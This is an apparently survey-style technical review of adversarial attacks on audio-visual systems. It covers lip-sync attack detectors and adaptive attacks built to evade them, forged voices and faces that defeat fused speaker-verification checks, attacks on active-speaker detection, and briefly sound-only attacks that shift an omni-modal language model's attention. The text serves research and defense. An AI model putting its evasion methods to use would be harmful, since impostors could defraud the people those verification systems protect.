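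Average word error rates could mislead here, because some failed transcripts are much longer than the speech. In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), an attack made Whisper Large transcribe a ten-word sentence about going home from a park as 24 words that mention the Olympics and repeat "have fun watching people?" three times. Its word error rate was over 200%, whereas a model that wrote nothing would score 100%. A few transcripts like this could make one recognizer look much worse than another, so it would be useful to also report the share of clips with at least half the words wrong.

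The choice of target sentences could matter even more. Clean video would do little to resist an attack that changes "pat" to "bat", because the two words look alike on the lips. Changing "pat" to "seven" would make the audio conflict with the lip movements. If seeing the lips protects a recognizer, the second kind of attack should need a noticeably larger change to the audio than the first, and the difference should shrink or vanish when the same attacks target a sound-only model.

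## Can a mismatch between lips and sound reveal an attack?

Seeing the speaker's lips may not stop a recognizer from transcribing the attacker's sentence, but it could still help reveal the attack. Lip movements normally match speech, so a perturbation might create a mismatch that a second network can detect. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) built a detector based on this idea and tested it on the two recognizers from the previous section, one for single words (LRW) and one for six-word commands (GRID).

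### How the detector scores a clip

The detector uses SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman introduced in *Out of time* to measure the time offset between the sound and picture of a television broadcast. One half of SyncNet turns five frames of the mouth, or 0.2 seconds of video, into a list of 256 numbers. The other half does the same for 0.2 seconds of sound.

Chung and Zisserman trained both halves on about 600 hours of BBC news. Training made the two lists more similar when the sound and video came from the same moment, and less similar when the sound came from another moment in the same clip, up to two seconds away. The speaker was the same in both cases, so SyncNet had to learn timing rather than which voice goes with which face.

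To score a clip, the detector slides along the video and compares each five-frame window with the sound at every offset $k$ within one second either way. With $v_t$ for the video features of window $t$, $a_{t+k}$ for the sound features at offset $k$, and $T$ for the number of windows, the average distance is

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert v_t - a_{t+k} \rVert_2 .$$

If lips and sound match, one offset gives a much smaller distance than the others. The confidence score measures how far that smallest distance lies below the median:

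$$C = \operatorname{median}_k D(k) - \min_k D(k).$$

The detector flags any clip whose $C$ is below a threshold. Suppose the smallest distance is 7 and the median is 13. Then $C$ is 6, close to the score Chung and Zisserman give for typical matching clips. If a perturbation raises the smallest distance to 9 and doesn't affect the median, $C$ falls to 4, and a detector with a threshold of 5 flags the clip. A clip whose sound is just late keeps its high score, because the same low distance occurs at a different offset.

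Synchrony between lips and sound is harder to judge in short clips. SyncNet found the right offset 81% of the time from a single 0.2-second window, and over 99% of the time when Chung and Zisserman averaged over a whole clip. In *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) also found that scores vary more for shorter videos. LRW clips last only 1.16 seconds, so the detector has little to average.

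### Better attacks are harder to catch

Ma and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Ma and colleagues attacked a word recognizer on LRW with white-box FGSM and a stronger iterative attack closely related to PGD. Without an attack, the recognizer gets 97.20% of words right.

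| Sound budget | Video budget | FGSM: words right | FGSM: AUC | Iterative: words right | Iterative: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 16 | 10.40% | 0.99 | 0.00% | 0.90 |
| 256 | 16 | 32.80% | 0.90 | 0.00% | 0.84 |
| 1024 | 4 | 15.20% | 0.98 | 0.07% | 0.78 |
| 256 | 4 | 38.27% | 0.83 | 0.07% | 0.77 |

An attacker using FGSM has to compromise, since the quieter perturbations are harder to detect but leave more words intact. The iterative attack removes most of that conflict. At the smallest budgets, it spoils nearly every word, and its AUC is the lowest in the table. (The paper's text says that accuracy under this attack reached 7%, but its table shows nothing above 0.07%.)

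The last two iterative results are so similar because the attacks were nearly the same. With a video budget of 4, the attack took only five steps of size 64 on the sound, so no sample could change by more than 320, even when the audio budget allowed 1024.

On GRID, attacks that aim for an exact sentence are easier to detect than attacks that aim for a rough match. Ma and colleagues counted a partly targeted attack as successful if the transcript's word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, was below 50%. The detection AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 for these attacks and between 0.83 and 0.90 for fully targeted attacks, which had to produce the exact sentence. Fully targeted attacks needed louder perturbations and succeeded less often. With budgets of 1024 and 4, their perturbations peaked 34 dB below the speech, compared with 40 dB below for partly targeted attacks, and they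 succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 99%.

All of these attacks changed both the sound and the video, but the FGSM results hint at what would happen if an attack changed only one. At a sound budget of 256, cutting the video budget from 16 to 4, which doesn't affect FGSM's change to the sound, lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.83. With no change to the video, the AUC would probably be even lower, so a fairly quiet attack on the sound alone may be harder to detect than the two-stream attacks in the table. At a sound budget of 1024, the same cut lowered the AUC only from 0.99 to 0.98, which suggests that a loud enough perturbation can be detected even if the video is unchanged.

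The definition of the score $C$ also limits how far an attack can lower it. If an attack moves the sound features by at most $r_a$ and the video features by at most $r_v$, no distance can change by more than $r_a + r_v$. The median can fall and the minimum can rise by at most that amount, so $C$ can drop by no more than $2(r_a + r_v)$. When the video is clean, $r_v$ is zero and the limit is $2r_a$.

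### What a flag means when attacks are rare

An operator can't tell from an AUC how many attacks the detector will catch or how many innocent clips it will flag. Ma and colleagues report neither rate, only F1 scores, which combine the two kinds of error into one number.

A model with an AUC of about 0.9 can catch most mismatches or fewer than a third, depending on how many false alarms are allowed. *PVSync* (Stephen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its newer lip-sync model could tell mouth shapes that fit a speech sound from ones that don't. The model's AUC was 0.909. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the matching pairs, it caught 73% of the mismatches. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught 28.5%.

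Suppose an attack detector has those same rates and checks 100,000 clips:

| Attacked clips | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 7,300 of 10,000 | 9,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 2,850 of 10,000 | 900 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 73 of 100 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 29 of 100 | 999 | 2.8% |

When one clip in a thousand is an attack, more than 97% of flags are false at either threshold. In general, with a share $p$ of clips under attack, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are real is

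$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

These figures are only a guide, because detectors with the same AUC can catch different shares of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Detection would be worse for the quietest iterative attack on LRW, where the AUC was 0.77. If the scores of clean and attacked clips formed two bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 41% of these attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate and about 10% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

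Whether this is good enough depends on what the system does after it flags an input. A voice assistant could ask the user to repeat a command, which takes little time. A service that transcribes thousands of uploaded videos would need people to check the flagged ones, and nearly all of that work would be wasted.

### Noise can look like an attack

The detector is based on the assumption that a perturbation weakens the link between lips and sound. But a small perturbation leaves the same words audible and the same lip movements visible. Ma and colleagues report that perturbations with a video budget of 4 changed no pixel by more than one brightness step in 255. A person watching the clip would notice no mismatch, and a perfect measure of lip-sync would not give it a lower score.

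SyncNet's score falls anyway, so the perturbation must be disturbing SyncNet's own features. Any added noise may disturb them, in which case the detector is partly a noise detector and will also flag unattacked speech recorded on a busy street. Ma and colleagues compared attacked clips only with unaltered ones. Adding random noise of the same size to the unaltered clips would have shown how much of the drop in score comes from the attack itself.

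Confidence scores vary widely even among recordings that nobody has tampered with. Nayak and colleagues collected average scores for several sets of videos, including 7.68 for GRID and 6.93 for LRW. The average was only 3.6 for scenes from the television series *Heroes* with the original English dialogue and the speaker in view. A threshold of 5 would suit GRID but reject most of those scenes. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from the variety of poses, lighting and camera angles, and perhaps from the video encoding.

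*Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* (2025) describes another detector that looks for inconsistencies between sound and picture in faked videos. The paper reports that video compression interferes with this detector too, by damaging the timing information in the picture.

A more logical check would compare the lips with the recognizer's transcript instead of with the sound. A successful attack creates a mismatch there. For example, the transcript might read "call the bank" while the speaker's lips form "good morning". But the check would have to tolerate many disagreements, because lip readers still get about a fifth of the words wrong even on TED talks.

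### An attack on both networks

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew everything about the recognizer but made no attempt to fool SyncNet. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both. If $y_t$ is the attacker's sentence and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold, the attacker could minimize

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\, x_v+\delta_v),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \tau - C(x_a+\delta_a,\, x_v+\delta_v)\big)$$

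within the usual budgets. The second term penalizes a confidence score below the threshold and vanishes once the clip passes, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. For an attack on the sound alone, $\delta_v$ is zero. The attacker then has fewer values to adjust, and the altered sound has to match the real lip movements.

Nobody appears to have published this attack on a lip-sync detector and a speech recognizer together, but Nayak and colleagues attacked SyncNet through the video. One FGSM step that changed pixels by 3 raised the smallest distance by 1.5 with no visible effect. That is about the difference between clips that people rated as well synchronized and clips they rated as badly synchronized, so an attacker could probably make genuine clips fail the check.

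Improving the score was much harder. Nayak and colleagues achieved only tiny improvements, and larger steps made the score worse. They suggest that a genuine clip is already close to its best possible score. An adaptive attacker has an easier task, because the attack on the recognizer has already lowered the clip's score and the attacker only needs to bring it back above the threshold. The attacker might also succeed by taking many small steps, since one large step can overshoot.

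Video generators show that a computer can optimize this kind of score. Wav2Lip, which Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, redraws a speaker's mouth to fit any sound track. They trained it to score well on one lip-sync network, then evaluated the results with another, the original SyncNet. Its fakes had a higher average confidence than real videos on LRW (7.490 against 6.931) and LRS3 (7.887 against 7.592), and a slightly lower one on LRS2. Optimizing for one network therefore also produced high scores on another. However, Wav2Lip replaces the whole mouth, and a perturbation of a few brightness steps may not be able to raise the score as much.

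Consistency checks in other fields have had mixed results against adaptive attacks. *ADC* (2021) mentions audio-visual correlation as a consistency check, but it develops attacks on object detectors that use scene context. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a check that compares the outputs of two vision models. An adaptive attack on this check badly damaged both models' performance while making their outputs more consistent.

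The check in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) held up much better. It compares images with their captions to find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through a model's training data. Its AUC was 0.987 against an ordinary attack, and three adaptive attacks lowered it by only 0.029 to 0.048. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because the check uses features from a separate model, while the attack had aligned image and caption in a different set of features. SyncNet is also separate from the recognizer it protects, which could help against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In *Push-Pull*, attacks on a network that matches faces to voices worked well when the attacker had the network's weights, but barely worked when the attacks were made using another model. But SyncNet's weights are public, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly.

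Yang, Lin and colleagues built a consistency check into the fused model and tested it with adaptive attacks on one stream at a time.

### When someone replaces the speech

A forger might replace the soundtrack of a video so that a politician appears to say something new. This is meant to fool people, whereas the attacks in Ma and colleagues' study are meant to fool a machine while people still hear the original words. The new speech doesn't match the original lip movements, so a consistency check could detect the forgery unless the forger also redraws the mouth.

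*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyncSpeech, a set of such forgeries made from the TED talks in LRS3. Some clips have only the sound replaced, and in others Wav2Lip also redrew the mouth. Half of the replacements used the same speaker's voice, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that the voice and face belonged to different people.

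Their detector, C-MIND, turns the sound and the mouth region into features $a_t$ and $v_t$ for each moment and combines them as

$$c_t = [\,a_t;\; v_t;\; a_t \odot v_t;\; |a_t - v_t|\,].$$

The third part multiplies the two lists number by number, which brings out agreement, and the fourth brings out differences. A final network then judges the whole two-second clip. A version without the moment-by-moment comparison, which summarized sound and lips separately over the whole clip, caught only about 6% of the forgeries in which the lips were original.

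Zong and colleagues trained C-MIND on 20,000 real and 20,000 forged clips. They also tested their own reproduction of a SyncNet detector and ten human viewers. The figures are the percentages of clips that each judged correctly:

| Clips | People | SyncNet | C-MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.6 | 25.6 | 99.1 |
| New sound, original mouth | 87.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| New sound, mouth redrawn by Wav2Lip | 36.1 | 79.7 | 94.2 |
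| New sound, mouth redrawn by Video-Retalking | not tested | 80.2 | 82.8 |

C-MIND's average on SyncSpeech, excluding the last row, is 95.813%. People caught only about a third of the Wav2Lip forgeries. The SyncNet detector flagged 74% of the real clips and about 80% of the forged ones, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart. That is surprisingly poor for clips that pair new sound with the original mouth movements, which SyncNet should be good at detecting, and the reproduction may understate its performance.

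C-MIND's accuracy drops to 82.775% (519 of 627 clips) on output from Video-Retalking, a generator not used in its training. C-MIND may have learned some patterns specific to Wav2Lip along with the general relationship between speech and lips. It can't depend entirely on those patterns, because it also detects forgeries that keep the original mouth. Zong and colleagues did not test C-MIND on compressed or noisy clips, or against an adaptive forger who trains a generator to evade it.

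False alarms are still a problem when forgeries are rare. C-MIND wrongly flagged 3 of the 320 real clips, or 0.9%. If one clip in a thousand were a Wav2Lip forgery, only about 9% of the clips it flagged would be forgeries. Because the test included so few real clips, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%.

Any detector of this kind is also limited by what the lips show. Stephen and colleagues' model matched the mouth shape for "p", "b" and "m" to the right group of sounds 98% of the time, but was right only 33% of the time for a group that includes "k" and "g", which speakers form at the back of the mouth. The model does not distinguish between sounds within a group, so a forgery that changes only "pat" to "bat" would probably go undetected.

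## Can voice or face alone defeat audio-visual speaker systems?

Person verification means deciding whether someone is who they claim to be. A banking app, for example, might ask a customer to say a sentence to the phone's camera and then compare the voice and face with an earlier recording. Active speaker detection means deciding which person on screen is talking.

Someone attacking a speaker verification system tries to pass as a particular person. An attack on active speaker detection succeeds if the system attributes speech to the wrong face or misses the speech. Researchers have attacked an active speaker detector with small perturbations in one stream at a time, but for verification most of the evidence comes from forged voices, faces and fingerprints.

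### How a system checks an identity

A verification system turns each recording into an embedding, a feature vector that training has made similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people. It stores the embedding $e$ of the customer's first recording and compares it with the embedding $g(x)$ of each later attempt, often by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{g(x)\cdot e}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}.$$

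This score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. The system accepts the attempt if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$.

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors a system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are the same. It's convenient for comparing systems, though a bank would probably choose a stricter threshold.

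Many systems that check both voice and face use late fusion, which *Audio-Visual Person Verification based on Recursive Fusion of Joint Cross-Attention* (2024) calls score-level fusion. Feature-level fusion combines the embeddings instead. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the fused score is

$$s = w\,s_{\text{voice}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{face}}.$$

### One forged score

Suppose a customer usually scores about 0.7 on both voice and face, and strangers score about 0.1 on each (invented figures). The system accepts anyone whose two scores average at least 0.4. An impostor with a good copy of the customer's voice scores 0.8 on voice and 0.1 on face. The average is 0.45, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face score is typical of a stranger.

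Requiring both scores to reach 0.4 would stop this impostor. But it would also lock out the real customer on a dark evening, when the voice scores 0.75 and the face only 0.3. The average of 0.525 would have let the customer in.

Raising the threshold on the average has the same drawback. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so with a face score of 0.1 the average can't exceed 0.55, however good the forged voice is. A threshold of 0.6 would block this attack, but it would also reject the customer in the dark. Giving the voice less weight makes the system more vulnerable to a forged face. With weights of 0.3 for voice and 0.7 for face, the forged voice gives 0.31 and fails, but a forged face that scores 0.8 alongside a stranger's voice gives 0.59 and passes.

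A simple model shows how these rules compare over many attempts. Suppose that the voice check and the face check each have an equal error rate of 2%, that their errors are independent, and that the scores of customers and impostors form bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that forged voices score as well as real ones. If every system rejects 2% of genuine customers, the false acceptance rates are:

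| System | Ordinary impostors | Impostors with a forged voice |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 2% | 98% |
| Face only | 2% | 2% |
| Average of both | 0.009% | 20% |
| Both must pass | 0.14% | 3.7% |

Averaging voice and face resists forged voices far better than the voice-only baseline but far worse than the face-only baseline. Requiring both to pass comes much closer to the face-only baseline, but it accepts more ordinary impostors than averaging does.

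Requiring both checks is still less secure against a forged voice than using the face check alone. A genuine customer can fail either check, so each has to be more lenient to keep total false rejections at 2%, and the more lenient face check accepts 3.7% of strangers. Keeping both checks at their original thresholds would hold acceptances with a forged voice to about 2% but raise false rejections to about 4%.

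### What lips add in noise

Noise can make speaker verification by voice fail even without an attacker. In *Learning Lip-Based Audio-Visual Speaker Embeddings with AV-HuBERT*, Shi, Mohamed and Hsu (2022) adapted the lip-reading speech model AV-HuBERT to verification. They trained it to tell 5,994 speakers apart and used one of its internal feature vectors as the speaker embedding. To score a pair of recordings, they took ten four-second segments from each and averaged the cosine similarity over all 100 combinations.

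They tested it on two collections of recorded speech, VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2. The noisy figures are averages over four kinds of noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB:

| Test | Equal error rate, sound only | Equal error rate, sound and lips |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1, clean | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| VoxCeleb1, noisy | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| VoxCeleb2, clean | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| VoxCeleb2, noisy | 20.9% | 7.8% |

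Video of the lips improves speaker recognition even when the sound is clean, because the look of a person's mouth is a clue to identity. In speech recognition, it added almost nothing to clean sound. Showing the model the whole face helps more. In a version trained on 500 hours of labeled speech, this lowered the equal error rate on clean VoxCeleb2 clips from 3.7% to 2.8%.

With babble at −10 dB, a sound-only model trained with noise had an equal error rate of 48.1%, only slightly better than chance. The model that also used the lips stayed at 3.4%, so it must have taken nearly all of its information from the video. However, Shi and colleagues don't report results for a lips-only model, and the noisy sound may have made the combined model less accurate than a lips-only model would have been.

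Good performance in noise is little evidence that a system can resist quiet perturbations or forged voices, since a good forgery sounds clean. The same caution applies to *Noise-tolerant Audio-visual Online Person Verification using an Attention-based Neural Network Fusion* (2018), which describes a network that keeps working when either voice or face is corrupted or missing.

### Spoofing one trait at a time

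Biometrics researchers call a fake trait a "spoof", whether it is a cloned voice, a printed photo or a gelatin fingerprint. Rodrigues and colleagues (2009) and Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) showed that spoofing one trait could be enough to defeat a system that combines several, as Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) recount in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*. Many had assumed that an impostor would have to spoof every trait.

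Those two studies simulated the attack by replacing the impostor's score for the spoofed trait with one drawn from genuine users' scores, as in the model above. Biggio and colleagues don't say which traits the two studies combined. Their own experiments used faces and fingerprints, so the results are evidence about how fusion rules behave, but not about how easily a forged voice succeeds.

Biggio and colleagues found the assumption of a perfect spoof too pessimistic. Scores from real fakes usually fell between those of strangers and those of genuine users, which they describe as

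$$s_{\text{fake}} = \alpha\,s_{\text{genuine}} + (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{impostor}},$$

where $\alpha$ varies from one fake to the next. It averaged 0.91 for photos of the victim's face taken with the victim's cooperation and shown to the camera, but about 0.40 for latex fingerprints and 0.38 for face masks.

They then compared fusion rules on fakes that they had not used to develop this model. They paired faces and fingerprints of different people at random to make virtual users, and set each rule's threshold to reject 2% of genuine ones. The figures are false acceptance rates in percent:

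| Fusion rule | Ordinary impostors | Fake fingerprint only | Fake face only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Minimum (both must pass) | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues' extended likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 |

Requiring both the face and the fingerprint to pass made the system more vulnerable to fake fingerprints than adding their scores did. The bell-curve model gave the opposite result. Biggio and colleagues explain that the threshold has to be low to avoid rejecting genuine users. Their rule also applied the same threshold to both traits, although the fingerprint check was more accurate. A threshold low enough to accept genuine users with poor face scores may have been much too lenient for fingerprints, and separate thresholds might have worked better.

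The likelihood ratio divides how probable a pair of scores is for a genuine user by how probable it is for an impostor. Rodrigues and colleagues' version includes possible spoofs when it estimates impostors' scores, which should make it more likely to reject mismatched scores. In this test, it accepted more fakes of both kinds than the ordinary version did. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that spoofs are perfect. But the results varied widely over 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for this rule on fake fingerprints, so the ranking of the rules is uncertain.

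### Forged voices with forged faces

In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), Mandalapu, Reddy and colleagues recorded the faces and voices of 103 people on five smartphones and averaged the scores of a face recognizer and a voice recognizer. For a replay attack, they played a person's video on a monitor with loudspeakers and filmed it with a phone. For a synthetic attack, they swapped faces in videos and used a neural network to resynthesize the speech. They set the acceptance threshold so that one ordinary impostor in a thousand would pass.

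| Test | Face only | Voice only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, no attack, quiet session | 0.26% | 5.31% | 4.99% |
| Replay attacks accepted | 96.87% | 25.93% | 28.46% |
| Synthetic attacks accepted | 38.77% | 99.68% | 99.83% |

The attacks on the fused system combined a fake voice with a fake face, but they still give some evidence of the voice's influence. Only 38.77% of the swapped faces passed the face check, while 99.83% of the combined attacks passed the fused check. If both figures describe the same attempts, at least 61% of the attempts passed the fused check with a face that the face check would have rejected. An impostor's own face would probably score lower than a swapped one, so a forged voice alone might succeed less often.

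In every row, the fused result is close to the voice result. Without an attack, the fused system was also much less accurate than the face recognizer alone. The likely cause is that the two recognizers score on different scales. The face score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, while the voice score is an unbounded log-likelihood ratio. Mandalapu and colleagues call their method simple averaging and mention no rescaling, so a voice score of 20 would outweigh any face score. The experiment therefore shows how badly score fusion can fail, but a system with matched scales could be harder to fool.

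The forgeries are no longer very hard to make. In *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes*, Korshunov, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned existing software to particular people and fooled a face recognizer and a speaker recognizer more than 90% of the time. They tested the two recognizers separately, not as a fused system.

Korshunov and colleagues created the voices in their videos with voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the timing of the original speech. An impostor could speak to the camera, showing their own face, while software converts their voice into the customer's. The lips would still match the words, so a lip-sync check would probably not detect the conversion.

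### Small perturbations of a voice

An adversarial attack on verification would leave the recording sounding like the impostor while moving its embedding toward the customer's. With score-level fusion, altered sound can't affect the face score, so the attacker can reuse any attack on a voice-only system but has to raise the voice score further. In the earlier example, a voice score of 0.4 is enough for the voice-only system, but the fused system requires 0.7 to make up for a face score of 0.1. Adding the face score blocks the attack only if perturbations within the budget can raise the voice score to 0.4 but not to 0.7. This reasoning doesn't extend to feature-level fusion, as in AV-HuBERT, because the audio and visual streams interact.

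There seem to be few or no published tests of face-and-voice verification against attacks that alter only the voice or only the face. The summary table of adversarial attacks in Wen and colleagues' survey includes two on speaker recognition, but neither targets a system that also checks the face. A proper test would report separately how often the system accepts altered voices and altered faces. *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022) similarly groups forged videos by which stream the forger changed.

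### Which face is talking?

*Push-Pull* tests this for active speaker detection by attacking TalkNet. This model takes a sequence of face images of one person and the accompanying sound, and estimates the probability that the person is speaking in each frame. Each stream has its own encoder. Cross-attention then adds information from each stream to the features of the other. The model concatenates the results and relates each moment to the rest of the clip.

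TalkNet's mean average precision was 92.58% on the 8,015 evaluation clips of AVA Active Speaker, a standard collection. For the attacks, the researchers drew 450 clips that it had classified correctly, with the person speaking in half of them, so its score before any attack was 100%. A random ranking of these 450 clips would score about 50%.

They used three methods that take repeated small steps: PGD, MIM and the basic iterative method, which has neither momentum nor random starting points. At the budget they used for their main results, no audio sample could change by more than 0.0005 and no pixel by more than 0.5. White-box PGD had these effects:

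| Stream under attack | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Sound | 99% |
| Video | 77% |
| Both | 65.2% |

Attacking only the sound did almost nothing, while attacking only the video did most of the damage that attacking both did. The researchers suggest that this is because a clip contains far fewer audio samples than pixels. The task may also contribute, since everyone on screen shares the same soundtrack and only the video can show which face is talking.

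The results also depend on the size limits set for the perturbations. If the sound runs from −1 to 1 and has a typical level of 0.1, a change of 0.0005 is about 46 dB weaker than the recording, and a louder perturbation might have worked. If pixels run from 0 to 255, a change of 0.5 is half a brightness step. Ordinary video files store whole steps, so such a perturbation would mostly be lost, and an attacker might need a larger one in practice.

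People could barely detect the changes. Five volunteers each compared 12 attacked clips with the originals and matched a reference clip to the right one 53.33% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

*Push-Pull* also reports transfer attacks computed on two variants of TalkNet, one without cross-attention and one with a different sound input. These attacks barely worked, even when they altered both the sound and the image.

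The experiment didn't include a detector that uses only sound or only video, so it can't show whether fusion helped or hurt. Sound alone can reveal that someone is speaking but not who, so even at 77%, TalkNet may well have beaten a sound-only detector given clean audio.

### Pushing speech and silence apart

*Push-Pull* adds a training loss, the audio-visual interaction loss, as a defense. It acts on each frame's audio and video embeddings, which fall into two groups according to whether the person is speaking. An attacker has to move a frame from one group to the other, so the loss is meant to make each group compact and increase the distance between them.

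The loss has four possible terms. Let $c_a^s$ and $c_a^n$ be the average sound embeddings of speaking and non-speaking frames, and $c_v^s$ and $c_v^n$ the video averages. The first term makes the averages for speaking and non-speaking less alike within each stream:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \cos(c_a^s, c_a^n) + \cos(c_v^s, c_v^n).$$

$\mathcal{L}_2$ draws each embedding toward the average of its own group, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ draws the sound and video averages of the same group together. $\mathcal{L}_4$ penalizes the distance between the sound embedding $e_{a,i}$ and the video embedding $e_{v,i}$ of the same frame:

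$$\mathcal{L}_4 = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{speaking}}\lVert e_{v,i}-e_{a,i}\rVert_2 + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{not speaking}}\lVert e_{v,i}-e_{a,i}\rVert_2.$$

The researchers gave each term they used a weight of 0.1 and added it to TalkNet's usual loss. They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked clips to the training data. The table shows mean average precision in percent, with both streams under white-box attack:

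| Training | All clips, no attack | Basic iterative | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.58 | 49.53 | 49.30 | 47.79 |
| Adversarial (basic iterative) | 92.15 | 62.70 | 59.26 | 60.01 |
| $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 92.05 | 92.65 | 90.69 | 88.93 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_2$ | 92.46 | 66.91 | 67.89 | 64.11 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_4$ | 91.81 | 93.86 | 93.34 | 93.15 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_4$ with adversarial (MIM) | 91.70 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.97 |

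Some scores are higher under attack than without one because the attacks used only clips that every model had classified correctly. That smaller selection probably also explains why the ordinary model scores 47.79% under PGD here but 65.2% in the earlier test.

Taken at face value, the results show that $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_4$ together nearly cancel the attack's effect and lower the score on clean clips by less than one point. But $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ together oddly score below 68% under attack, although $\mathcal{L}_1$ alone scores between 81% and 83% and $\mathcal{L}_2$ alone about 90%. The researchers report one model for each combination and chose the best combination on the same clips used to score it, so luck in training may account for part of its lead.

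The scores above 99% need a more careful check, because the model scored only between 52% and 55% after adversarial training with MIM alone. Adding the two terms may have made the model robust, or it may have left gradients that no longer lead the attacker to a successful perturbation. Raising the perturbation budget step by step would help distinguish these explanations, because any working attack must succeed once the budget is large enough.

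One result already suggests that the searches were imperfect. Besides its final output, TalkNet has a sound output and a video output that matter only in training. Attacks on all three outputs damaged the final output more than attacks on it alone. An ideal search aimed only at the final output should do at least as much damage to it.

*Push-Pull* reports no adaptive attack on the interaction loss. The attacker had the defended model's weights, but maximized only TalkNet's usual losses and never targeted the separation that the defense creates. An adaptive attacker could try to move a speaking frame's embeddings straight to the non-speaking averages:

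$$\min_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\; \lVert e_a(x_a+\delta_a)-c_a^n\rVert_2 + \lVert e_v(x_v+\delta_v)-c_v^n\rVert_2.$$

The defended models were also tested only against attacks on both streams. If one stream were clean, the attacker could move only one of the two embeddings in this way, and the two would no longer match. The interaction loss trains the embeddings to match on clean clips, but it doesn't train the model which one to rely on when they differ.

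## Do pretrained encoders and omni-modal models withstand single-stream attacks?

The classifiers, recognizers and speaker systems in the previous sections each perform one task. Many newer systems reuse encoders pretrained on large collections of clips for no particular task, and some pass the encoders' output to a large language model. An omni-modal model is a language model that takes sound, video and text together, so a user can ask it, for example, which instrument in a clip is off screen. An attack on the sound alone made one such model answer almost every question wrong. But the added sound was louder than the original, and attacks on two newer models barely worked.

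### How sound and video reach the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector. An omni-modal model turns sound and video into vectors of the same length and places them in one sequence with the user's question.

*SoundBreak* describes how VideoLLaMA2 processes sound and video together. The software measures the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A pretrained audio encoder called BEATs turns these measurements into embeddings, and a projection layer converts them to the length that the language model uses. A visual encoder based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, produces the video tokens. The language model then processes the audio and video together in 28 transformer layers. Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni have a similar design, with a sound encoder modeled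 on Whisper's.

In each layer, every token collects information from the tokens before it through a process called attention. The model scores how relevant each of those tokens is, then converts the scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, as Tian and Xu's localization model does for the cells of a frame. The weights add up to 1, so the sound tokens can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. Suppose that, when producing its answer, the model gives 50% of the weight to the video, 30% to the sound and 20% to the question (invented figures). If an attacker raises every sound token's score by 2, their exponentials grow about 7.4 times. The sound then gets 76% of the weight and the video only 17%, although the attacker hasn't changed the video.

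An attacker can therefore do harm by changing what the sound tokens contain or how much attention they get. Pretrained encoders add a further risk. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model inherits the weaknesses of the encoders it reuses, so perturbations that fool a stand-alone encoder may also fool the larger model.

### One added sound for every clip

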